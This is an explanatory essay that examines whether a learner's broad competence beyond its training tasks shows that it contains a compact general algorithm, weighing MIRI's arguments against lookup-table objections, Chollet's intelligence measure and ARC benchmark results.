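# Does broad competence beyond the training tasks show that a learner contains a compact general algorithm?

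## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Natural selection favored our ancestors only for surviving and reproducing. They spent their days finding food, avoiding predators, making simple tools and dealing with one another. Yet their descendants prove theorems, work out how stars burn, and have landed on the Moon. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but people build dams and aircraft without an instinct for either.

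Some researchers infer from this record that the brain contains something simple and general, which works on stellar physics for much the same reason that it worked on tracking animals. On this compact-mechanism view, they expect to find something similar in any artificial system that is competent far beyond its training. Their opponents hold the many-innovations view, which is that broad competence comes mainly from a large stock of separately acquired improvements, many of them useful for many things, and that the two kinds of system would look alike from the outside. The two sides disagree about how much a system's range of abilities reveals about what is inside it.

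### Learners, searches and algorithms

A learner is any system whose behaviour is shaped by experience or selection. Examples include a child learning a language and a neural network. A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units, and the connections between them have adjustable numbers called weights.

The outer search is the process that shapes the learner by keeping what scores better. Natural selection is one such search, with surviving offspring as the score. *The Problem* (2025), from the research nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compares writing a learning algorithm to "designing the principle of evolution". Engineers write the search, which uses data to produce a learned mechanism inside the network. They don't understand in detail how that mechanism works.

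For neural networks, the usual outer search is gradient descent. In the simplest case, the learner has one weight, *w*, and multiplies every input by it. If *w* starts at 1 and the input is 2, the learner outputs 2. The right answer is 6, so the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* slightly lowers the error. With a step size of 0.05, gradient descent raises *w* to 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8, which improves the output to 3.6. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3, where the error is zero. A large network has billions of weights, and gradient descent adjusts them together in the same way. Each step depends only on the slope at the current weights, without any calculation of where later steps will lead.

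The training distribution is the range of situations, with their frequencies, on which the outer search scored the learner. Anything outside that range is out of distribution (OOD). The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* gives the example of a network that learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and classifies a leopard-print sofa as a leopard. Its training data contained no sofas, and spots had presumably been enough to identify a leopard. By contrast, the one-weight learner has seen only the input 2, yet it answers 3,000 to an input of 1,000, which is correct if the true rule is "three times the input". It can do this partly because its designer made a learner that could only multiply.

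An algorithm is a procedure with definite steps, such as column addition. A child who knows column addition can add two numbers that nobody has added before, whereas a child who has only memorised the sums up to twelve can't go beyond them. Column addition has a short description but covers only one domain. A compact general algorithm would also have a short description, but it would account for most of a learner's competence across many unlike domains.

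### How Yudkowsky and Soares put it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Nate Soares, its president, are the best-known defenders of the compact-mechanism view. They also make claims about the goals of advanced AI and the danger it poses. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) condenses these claims to a prediction that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

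Soares gave an early and fairly cautious version of the argument in MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015). He found it implausible that people have only a collection of special-purpose modules, because they so readily master domains that were foreign to their ancestors. He added that if some key part of this ability evolved in the few million years since the common ancestor with chimpanzees, a relatively short list of insights might be enough to build it in a machine. A short list of insights is a looser idea than a single algorithm, and Soares also granted that general intelligence presumably consists of several faculties and their interactions.

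Yudkowsky went further in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Point 21 is about why a search would arrive at general competence at all. Yudkowsky thinks there is something like one answer, or one family of answers, to the questions of what the environment is like, how to find out, and which actions lead to which results, and that a simple outer search pushes learners towards it. A learner with a false belief makes wrong predictions, which lower its score. If its way of forming beliefs is faulty, it keeps making wrong predictions, and gradient descent can use those errors to correct the fault.

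In point 22 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky asserts that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated cognitive machines work, and why general intelligence exists instead of a collection of unrelated special-purpose solutions. He writes that humans can walk on the Moon because this structure suits any highly regular environment. Point 24 gives the paper's clearest illustration of the structure, though neither point defines it. The illustration is a system that practises arithmetic problems until its machinery reflects the common core of arithmetic. Someone might then train the system to answer 555 to 222 + 222. Yudkowsky expects that exception to break on problems far from the training examples, because the rest of the machinery is still doing arithmetic.

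Soares also used arithmetic in an essay of the same year. He argued that many different training scenarios push a system towards the same accurate and useful ways of thinking. He said a simple logical structure underlies these ways of thinking, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie what happens when four people pool their apples and divide them up. He compared this convergence to an attractor well, such as a bowl in which a marble released anywhere on the inside ends up at the bottom. Training on very different tasks, he argued, likewise ends up near the same way of thinking. He used the same comparison to explain how natural selection came upon general intelligence without understanding it or steering towards it.

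Soares adds that humans have not slid very far into the well. They outdo chimpanzees at an enormous variety of skills but are still not very "lawful" thinkers in absolute terms. If he is right, human competence is evidence only for a rough approximation to the simple structure, mixed with whatever else evolution left in the brain. He offers the view more as a summary than as a worked-out argument, and says that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind.

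Yudkowsky gave an example in a 2021 written dialogue with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more optimistic than he was about the dangers of AI. He remarked that it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but is nowhere near able to drive blue ones. Steering, braking and judging distance don't depend on a car's colour, so a search that optimises for driving red cars also produces the ability to drive blue ones, whether or not anyone wants it. Yudkowsky claims that the system would have this ability even if it had never driven a blue car, and would use it if something directed it to drive one.

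Nobody disputes the car example, but people disagree about how many other pairs of tasks are like it. Yudkowsky thinks that chipping a handaxe and proving a theorem have far more in common than they appear to, and that anyone who doesn't know what they share will imagine the two abilities as more separate than they are. Ngo replied that people also have the opposite bias, and tend to lump human capabilities together when they don't know the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or of the separate regions of cortex that serve them, would be much too ready to assume that any creature that sees can also hear. So someone who doesn't know the mechanisms can't tell from that alone which way to correct their guess. The car example doesn't help with handaxes and theorems, because everybody already knows what its two tasks share.

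Yudkowsky's terms for what a search may find are deep and shallow patterns. A shallow pattern fits the examples in the data and little beyond them, while a deep one exploits whatever makes the whole class of problems solvable. He put the language model GPT-3 down as an interaction among great numbers of memorised shallow patterns. The dialogue also contains a rough test: give the system a case mildly outside its data and see whether it fails. A model that can complete "27 × 18" but cannot give the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 would count as shallow. (Yudkowsky offered this as the sort of failure one might expect, then conceded that Codex, a model for writing computer code, had already shown the two skills to lie close together.)

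Shallow patterns might still produce impressive results within one field. Yudkowsky could not rule out a system that proved the ABC Conjecture, a notoriously hard problem in number theory, using a very wide memory of proof patterns and a very deep search, without abstracting mathematics as people do. By his own account, then, a spectacular result in a single domain is weak evidence for a deep mechanism, so his argument depends on competence across many domains.

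### The premises

Assembled from these texts, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The outer search scored the learner only on narrow tasks.
2. The learner is competent far beyond those tasks.
3. The best explanation is a mechanism that does not depend on the details of those tasks.
4. A search without foresight would find such a mechanism only if the mechanism were simple.

Conclusion: the learner probably contains a compact general algorithm.

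In support of premise 1, Soares points out that humanity reached the Moon without many generations of selection for skill at rocket engineering. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), writes that brains evolved under "literally zero selection pressure" to solve problems in astrophysics or category theory, a highly abstract branch of mathematics. The lack of direct selection for these skills seems secure, but the word "narrow" is more doubtful. Reproductive success is a single measure, but early humans could improve it by tracking prey, judging a rival's intentions, teaching a child or keeping a fire alight. The more varied those tasks were, the less surprising it is that humans later became competent at so many others.

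Bensinger also states premise 2 about as strongly as anyone, saying that evolution found a solution to other problems that happened to generalise to "millions of wildly novel tasks". He allows that human brains are not perfectly general and notes that they are bad at mental arithmetic. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) go further. They question whether humans are truly general at all, and they argue that AI should aim for specialisation instead of generality. Premise 2 probably still holds despite this criticism, because it only compares what people can do with what they were selected for. People could be very bad at most conceivable problems and still be competent far beyond foraging.

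The best short defence of premise 3 is in the 2021 dialogue, where Yudkowsky recalled an old debate with the economist Robin Hanson, a proponent of the many-innovations view. Yudkowsky had argued that humans have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no Car Design Cortex, and they design cars anyway, so whatever they use for it must have evolved for something else. This shows that people reuse old mechanisms on new problems, but not how many mechanisms they reuse. A hundred separate mechanisms, none of them specific to life on the savanna, would satisfy premise 3 as well as one would.

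That leaves premise 4 to rule out the hundred tools, and I would put most of the weight of the argument there.

The argument is roughly that a search that keeps only what scores better now cannot assemble a machine whose parts help only when all of them are in place, so any general mechanism it found must have had few parts. MIRI makes a related claim in *The Problem*: deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but both find "minimally viable simple solutions first" and then build on them step by step. That passage is about goals, and its example is the human taste for sweet and fatty food, which is a heuristic (a simple rule that works in a limited set of cases) rather than a general algorithm. Building step by step would also accumulate a large stock of innovations, provided each one improved the score when it was added. The argument does seem to rule out complicated mechanisms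 whose parts are useless alone, but it is much less clear that it rules out ones whose parts are each useful.

### An inference to the best explanation

The conclusion does not follow deductively from the premises. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, objects to this kind of step. A system might pass a test by a method specific to that test or by a general one, and inferring the method from the success is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. This is right about deduction, but premise 3 appeals to the *best* explanation, and such reasoning can be good without being deductively valid.

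Philosophers call this form of argument abduction, or inference to the best explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), revised in 2025, illustrates it with Tim and Harry, who ended their friendship after a terrible row. Someone who sees them jogging together would naturally conclude that they have made up. But if they are also former business partners who still have financial matters to discuss, that conclusion no longer looks safe, because those matters could also explain why they are together. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made the general point in 1989 that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be only "the best of a bad lot".

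How strongly broad competence supports the compact algorithm depends on which other hypotheses are considered. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that broad competence would appear with probability 0.5 if the learner contained a compact general algorithm, and with probability 0.01 if it contained only special-purpose modules. Someone who considers only these two hypotheses, and starts with equal confidence in each, should end up 98% confident in the compact algorithm (0.5 ÷ 0.51). Now suppose they add a third hypothesis, many widely useful innovations, under which broad competence would appear with probability 0.4, and start with a third of their confidence on each. They should then end up 55% confident in the compact algorithm (0.5 ÷ 0.91) and 44% confident in the innovations. When Soares dismissed the "disparate modules" hypothesis in *Four Background Claims*, he was arguing against the weakest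 of these three, and his reason for dismissing it counts only a little against the many-innovations view.

How fast machine ability could grow depends partly on which view is right. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, a self-described exploratory essay, works through the case of prediction. If one compact algorithm makes predictions in every field, improving it improves prediction in all of them, including fields nobody has tried yet, and returns on further investment can compound. If competence is an ensemble of narrow optimisers, each field must be learned separately, so a system that gets better at forecasting the weather need not get better at forecasting elections, and growth is considerably slower. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* takes the compact view to its extreme, holding that general intelligence is all or nothing and that ability rises sharply once a system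 has it. Innovations that arrive separately but apply widely would give something in between. A gain in one field would bring gains in some others, depending on how widely the innovation applied, and the pace of growth would depend on how quickly new innovations appeared.

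## What a compact general algorithm would be

"Compact" has at least four meanings when people apply it to general intelligence. It can mean that general intelligence has a short description, that it is one solver instead of many, that it uses only a few parts of a network, or that a small change to an existing system was enough to produce it. A system can be compact in one of these senses but not the others.

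### Four meanings of "compact"

The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program, in some fixed language, that specifies it. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) uses it to define machine intelligence. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very short description, because a one-line program can print it. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. The choice of language matters little for long strings, because changing it shifts every length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

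This measure ignores how much time and storage a thing needs, so even a huge lookup table can count as compact. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque imagines a room where someone who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sums. Book A gives the sum for every possible list, so it has 10²⁰⁰ entries. Book B, about the size of a pamphlet, has a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and four short procedures for working through the columns and carrying. Both books have short descriptions, because a program of a few lines could print Book A if it had enough paper.

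*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* uses "compact" in a different sense, to mean roughly "non-composite". General intelligence is compact in this sense if there are general solvers for real-world problems that are not ensembles of many narrow solvers.

AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter, shows how much this can differ from description length. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit in its shortest description. As observations come in, it drops the environments that don't fit them, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across those that remain. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) notes that the equation fits on a single line.

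Even so, *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* counts AIXI as composite, probably because AIXI predicts by pooling the forecasts of infinitely many programs, each describing one possible world. But the same equation could also be read as a single procedure, weighing and averaging, with the programs as the data it works on.

AIXI is a weak precedent for compact intelligence in a real machine because it is not computable, so nobody can run it exactly. No agent earns more reward on average across environments under AIXI's weights, although, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, others can beat it in particular environments. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* argues that ideal intelligence could well have a simple description, just as complicated chemistry emerges from simple physical laws. That seems fair for an ideal with unlimited computing power, but a brain has to choose well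 in limited time, and the shortcuts that make this possible might be numerous and specific to particular problems.

A network can also be compact in the sense that few of its parts are active at once. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each word or word fragment it processes. Different words and fragments use different weights, so this doesn't make the whole model smaller. Book A is the extreme case, since each answer uses only one of its 10²⁰⁰ entries.

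A small change to a system can have large effects whether or not the system itself is small. If a programmer reverses the sign of the scores in a strong chess program, it will select moves that help it lose, and will probably do this well. The edit is tiny because the program already generates legal moves and looks ahead. The same caution applies to small updates to a language model's weights, and to Soares's suggestion that a short list of insights separates humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees. Even if the list is short, it might be useless to an engineer who doesn't have the ape brain it adds to.

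The argument for the compact-mechanism view requires the mechanism to be both short to describe and a single procedure. A mechanism with a long description would be hard to reconcile with premise 4, that a search without foresight finds only simple things. A learner that relied on a huge stock of separate solvers would fit the many-innovations view, even if a short program could have generated all of them.

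### One solver, many solvers, or a way of making them

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* compares two hypotheses. The compact hypothesis is that there are non-composite algorithms that work efficiently in all the domains the real world presents, or at least in most of the important ones, though not necessarily in every domain a mathematician could invent. Efficiency is required because random search would eventually solve any problem with a finite number of candidate answers. The ensemble hypothesis is that such algorithms are hopelessly inefficient or don't exist, and that efficient general intelligence comes from combining many narrow solvers. A domain may need several solvers, some of which may also serve other domains.

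The essay favours the ensemble view, mainly because of evidence about the brain. Damage to one region of the visual cortex can leave adults unable to tell faces apart while they still recognise objects, and a very rare condition has the opposite effect. Six-month-old babies tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. This is good evidence that adult perception is specialised, but weaker evidence about where the specialisation comes from. In people born blind, the visual cortex handles other tasks, such as reading braille, so the same tissue can evidently learn quite different ones.

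One commenter on the essay objected that there are three kinds of agent. A simple agent applies one process to every task. A specialised ensemble has a set of special-purpose processes and can do little that they don't cover. A universally adaptable agent also needs special-purpose processes, but it can make new ones when it meets a new kind of task. The commenter thought that humans were clearly not simple agents and had features of both other kinds. The essay's author replied that the ensemble hypothesis was mostly meant to describe the adaptable agent, since the world contains too many kinds of problem for a fixed set of solvers.

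That clarification brings the two hypotheses closer together. An adaptable agent's way of learning domain-specific solvers is itself general, and it could have a short description. A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* similarly suggested that the closest thing people have to a general intelligence module may be a "skill acquisition module". The commenter argued that its reach depends on how easily people can map a new domain onto the ways of thinking they were born with.

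*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* still draws an important distinction between the two kinds of agent. Improving how an adaptable agent learns would mostly help it pick up new domains faster, whereas improving a simple agent's one process would make it more accurate everywhere. The commenter expected some improvements to an adaptable agent to help across many domains too, such as a better way of building solvers or a better substrate for them all to run on. The commenter added that even a simple agent has to learn facts about chess positions that are no use in Go. If so, a lack of transfer from chess to Go is only weak evidence of which kind of agent it is.

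Yudkowsky's remark about walking on the Moon suggests that a highly structured world favours a single solver, and they disagreed about this too. The essay's author expected that the more exploitable structure a world has, the more general its best algorithms will be. The commenter's counterexample compared two landscapes in which the task is to find high ground. The first is a broad hill under a lot of random noise. The noise limits how well any method can do, but the best method is simple because it only has to model the hill. The second is a nearly flat plain with a hundred tall, thin spikes. It has a lot of structure to exploit, but a solver has to find and deal with the spikes one at a time. So knowing that the world is regular doesn't tell us whether one algorithm can exploit all its regularities.

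### Where the generality sits

A system's generality could lie in its learning rule, the mechanism that learning produces, its stored knowledge, or the procedure it runs on a particular problem. It is often spread across several of these.

A pocket calculator doesn't learn, so all its generality comes from the procedure it runs, such as column addition. Yudkowsky's parable *Artificial Addition* describes a world where calculators instead store sums that experts have typed in for numbers up to one hundred, and return an error for "two hundred plus two hundred". Researchers there propose storing more sums, or having the machine learn them from the web, because none of them knows the rule that generates them all. The parable works because arithmetic has a short rule, but it is disputed whether general competence has one.

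AlphaZero, introduced by the AI company DeepMind in 2017, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. DeepMind used the same training recipe for all three games, and the same kind of look-ahead search during play, but trained a separate network for each, so the chess network can't play Go. The recipe was general, at least across board games of this kind, but each mechanism it produced was specific to one game.

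AlphaZero's chess network also shows that a short description can reveal little about a mechanism. The network has millions of weights and may contain thousands of separate rules of thumb about chess positions. But it learned only from its own games, so the training code, the rules of chess and the same starting random numbers would in principle be enough to recreate it exactly. Its shortest description is therefore no longer than those three things combined.

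A few hundred lines of code are enough to train a small language model, but nobody could recreate a large one from its training code alone, because the result also depends on the text. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion words and word fragments. A short training program is little evidence that the finished model has a short description, because a full description might also have to include much of what the model learned from that text.

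A language model learns facts, such as the capital of Peru, but it can also learn procedures. If a user puts a few examples of a made-up code in the prompt, a capable model will often work out the code and apply it to a new message, without any change to its weights. Gradient descent has then produced a mechanism that can itself do some learning. The model's broad competence could come mostly from this ability or mostly from stored knowledge.

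Humans inherit a learning system through the genome, and the genome's size limits how much detail it can specify about the brain. Education adds stored knowledge and procedures, some of which, like column addition, work best with pencil and paper. Another commenter on *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* observed that humanity took hundreds of years to develop mathematics and engineering that students now learn in a few.

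This complicates the comparison between evolution and machine learning. Natural selection shaped the genome, and much of what the genome provides is a way of learning. The nearest equivalent in AlphaZero is the training recipe, which engineers wrote, and not the network that gradient descent produced. If human generality does sit mainly in a compact inherited way of learning, that would show that a blind search can find one. But engineers already have compact ways of learning that apply to many domains, and we still wouldn't know whether the networks they train contain another. Language models can learn a code from a prompt, which is some reason to think they might, though that ability need not be compact either.

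### The lookup table and the storage reply

We can't tell from behaviour alone which of these mechanisms a system has. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would pass a Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. A large team of programmers first records every conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies all make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a recorded conversation that starts with it and types the second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that starts with those three sentences and types the fourth, and so on. The machine has a sensible answer to anything the judge could type, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

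Block argued that the same method would work for a robot. An intelligent being could have senses that distinguish only finitely many inputs in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to every possible history of inputs. For any behaviour over a limited period, however broad, some table would therefore produce it, so no display of competence logically entails a compact algorithm.

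In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) disputes the comparison with a toaster. If scientists had a working computer model of a mind, they could turn it into a table automatically, without anyone thinking up the replies. McDermott argues that nobody could then dismiss the possibility that the table was as intelligent as the model. Even if he is right, the model and the table would behave identically but work very differently, which is enough to support Block's point about mechanisms.

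The obvious problem with the table is its size. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations for an hour-long test, based on 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ sensible possibilities for each, and grants that this exceeds the number of particles in the universe. His main answer is that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing about a definition of intelligence. But someone studying what is inside an actual learner can reasonably set aside machines that could never exist.

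Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculated how long a machine could last in a Turing test by looking up its replies in a stored table. He took 10²⁰⁰ bits as a generous upper limit on what the universe can store. The number of possible conversations doubles with each added bit, so a table of that size covers only about 670 bits of conversation. At one bit per character, this is around 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, about 800 words would be enough to expose the machine. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, also allowed for the time signals take to cross the machine, which cut the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits per cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

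A judge can't try every conversation, so Shieber also had to infer a general capacity from a sample. If a machine can handle at most half of all possible lines of questioning and the judge picks 1,000 at random, the chance that it handles more than three quarters of those is below 1 in 10²⁷. A machine that does this well can therefore almost certainly handle most of the questions it wasn't asked, provided they come from the same range as the sample. This means a real machine that passes must be compressing to some extent.

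But "some compression" is a very weak condition. Shieber calls a system compact if its storage doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, which excludes little besides giant tables. Levesque's Book A is impossible for the same reason as Block's machine, but there are options between it and Book B. The person in the room could keep a running total and look up each addition in a table that covers every possible total and every ten-digit number. That table would have about 2 × 10²¹ entries, which makes it more than 170 orders of magnitude smaller than Book A, but the person would still be looking up nearly everything.

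Block pointed out that a machine meant only to do as well as most people might need just a relatively small number of recorded conversations and a set of tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and answering with stock phrases. More capable systems could combine much better components. A million separate one-megabyte programs would take up about 8 × 10¹² bits, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Relative to a table of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, that collection is compressed almost as much as a single one-megabyte algorithm would be.

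## What counts as competence beyond the training tasks

Shieber's sampling argument covers only questions from the same range as the sample, whereas the argument for a compact general algorithm concerns competence outside that range. The first two premises of the argument for a general algorithm, that the training was narrow and that the competence goes far beyond it, both depend on where the training range ends.

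### Four ways a task can be new

The mildest form of novelty is a new sample from the training distribution. For a network trained to add numbers of up to 16 digits, this could be a pair of 16-digit numbers that was not in its training data. There are nearly 10³² pairs of 16-digit numbers, so a network that reliably adds new ones hasn't simply memorised its sums. But it is still performing the same task that the outer search scored it on.

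An instance longer or larger than those in training, such as a sum of two 32-digit numbers, lies outside the training distribution. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, describes how networks go from near-perfect answers to random guessing once the numbers are longer than any in training. Some improved designs reach two or three times the training length before they fail. Wei trained a network on numbers of up to 16 digits, and it then added million-digit numbers without a mistake. Each position in this network responds only to its neighbours and follows the same rule as every other position, and the values settle into discrete symbols so that small errors don't build up. Column addition has the same features, so Wei's design supplied much of what the network needed before training began.

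A learner may also meet a new combination of familiar parts. For example, a learner that has practised adding and multiplying separately might have to add two numbers and multiply the result by a third. The puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) are of this type. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Vakde points out in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every puzzle has a different rule, but that the training puzzles contain every concept used in the evaluation puzzles. Vakde's small network learned from scratch in an hour and a half and solved 44% of the evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC, but only 7% in the harder second version.

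In a new domain, even the parts are unfamiliar. Astrophysics seems to be an example for a species that evolved by foraging.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the next, because many different rules fit the same training examples but give different answers elsewhere. Wei's network can add a million digits, but nobody would expect it to solve a grid puzzle. The four also have no fixed order in which a learner must achieve them. Wei notes that language models failed at long sums while they were already translating, summarising and writing code. An astrophysicist may likewise be unable to multiply two eight-digit numbers mentally. Failure on longer instances therefore doesn't refute premise 2, which is about reaching new domains.

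### What has to be known first

To tell whether a success lies outside the training distribution, we have to know what the training included. That's easy enough for humans doing astrophysics, but much harder for the leading language models, because the companies that build them don't publish the training text. For example, a model that explains an obscure theorem may have been trained on many explanations of it.

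The test may also have leaked into the training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Developers can search for exact copies of the questions, but a translation or a forum thread discussing the answers is harder to find. Hidden tests reduce the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, the newest ARC test, and 7.78% on games that the test's makers keep largely hidden, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Leakage might explain the gap, or the public games might just be easier.

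Even when the questions are hidden, developers can write thousands of similar ones and practise on those. François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised ARC, pointed out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a situation can be new to a system but familiar to its developers, who may have prepared the system for it. In that case, some of the generality belongs to the developers.

An unsolved problem can't leak in this way, since there is no answer to copy. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. The model can't have memorised that proof, but it had presumably read a great deal of related mathematics, so the proof could still be a new combination of familiar techniques.

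Appearance is a poor guide to how far a test lies from the training data. A blue car looks different from a red one but needs the same driving. A 32-digit sum looks much like a 16-digit one, yet many networks trained on 16-digit sums fail at it. A network that has learned something separate for each digit position has had no training on the seventeenth, but that position is nothing new to a network that applies one rule everywhere. A task's distance from the training data therefore depends partly on the learner's mechanism. This threatens to make the argument circular, because the distance was supposed to be evidence about the mechanism.

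### Chollet's measure

Chollet's 2019 proposal offers a partial way out, because it measures the distance between tasks without looking inside the learner. He argued that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, since developers can buy it with enough data or enough built-in knowledge. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill, given what it knew at the start and what it has experienced since. Without the weights he gives to different tasks and courses of training, the formula is:

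intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty, priors and experience are all fractions of the description length of a solution to the task. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing given the shortest program that solves the training cases. If the training cases are 16-digit sums, that program is probably column addition, which works at any length, so the generalisation difficulty of 32-digit sums would be close to zero even if networks do badly on them. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before training, and experience is the share that it took from its data.

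Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first began with a tenth of the solution and gained another fifth from practice, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second began with half and gained the other half from practice, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.6.

Nobody can calculate these scores for real systems, because there is no general way to find the shortest program for a task. ARC is a practical substitute. Its puzzles are meant to require only basic knowledge people have from early childhood, such as counting and the idea that objects persist, and each puzzle gives only a few examples.

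### The ARC tests in late 2026

Programs now solve most of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 contest winner scored 91.25% on hidden puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the 2025 winner.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions taken with the number that people needed on their first try. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as this human baseline. The best verified score on the hidden games was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. By December, several models had gone far beyond that:

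| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | – |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the other figures come from Faisal. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness lets the model carry forward the notes it selects. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

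By any ordinary standard, these models learn unfamiliar games efficiently. But the score only counts experience gained inside the game, whereas Chollet's formula also charges a system for everything relevant that it brought along. The models brought what they had learned from an enormous amount of text, and perhaps from similar games. (People bring a childhood of play, so the comparison isn't entirely one-sided.)

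ARC Prize also observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing the mechanics as logical rules and using a private shorthand for planning. These compact descriptions of individual games don't show that GPT-6 Astra contains a compact general algorithm, because the machinery that produces them could still be large and varied.

Very different methods can also solve puzzles from the same family. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a program with no neural network, which searches for short rules that fit the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the previous year's winning neural network, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, and they report that the combination did better than either part alone. So even within one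 family of puzzles, two different methods can each contribute something the other lacks.

### Was the training narrow?

A language model is first trained to predict the next word or word fragment. This single objective can cover many tasks, because the text includes chemistry textbooks, court judgments, chess commentaries and computer code, and a model predicts the next line of a proof better if it can follow the proof. When such a model answers questions about chemistry and law, training has already scored it on both subjects. Later training by reward adds more tasks, and how far its effects spread is a separate question.

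In a 2021 dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky recalled that Hanson had expected engineers to need separate training for many specific domains. He said GPT-3 was strong evidence against this, because it had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than even he had argued for. He was right that one plain design was enough. But OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on all those domains at once, using a single body of text. Its range is evidence that one network can learn many subjects together, but much weaker evidence that it could handle subjects missing from that text.

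In the made-up example from earlier, special-purpose modules had almost no chance of producing broad competence. But if the training covered most subjects, the search could have built a module for each one, and together they could produce broad competence too. If the probability that they would do so is raised to 0.4, the same as for the many innovations, someone who began with equal confidence in all three hypotheses should end up only 38% confident in the compact algorithm (0.5 ÷ 1.3), barely more than the third they started with.

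Human evolution may also have trained our ancestors more broadly than it seems. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, proposes that problems which look new share abstract relations, including similarity, covariation (things changing together) and causality, and that these were present in nearly every problem our ancestors faced. Natural selection can build complex adaptations only to conditions that recur over many generations, and truly new problems don't recur, so Koenigshofer rejects the popular theory that general intelligence evolved as an adaptation to novelty. A hunter who infers from a bent stem that an animal has passed and an astronomer who infers a planet from a star's wobble are both reasoning from an effect to an unseen cause. On this account, selection did favor some of the abilities that astronomy requires.

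Koenigshofer seems to dismiss novelty too quickly. If the climate or the tactics of rival groups kept changing, unfamiliar problems would have kept arising, even if no particular problem ever came back. Selection could have favoured ways of learning that coped with them. But these would have worked only if the unfamiliar problems had something in common, which could plausibly be Koenigshofer's abstract relations.

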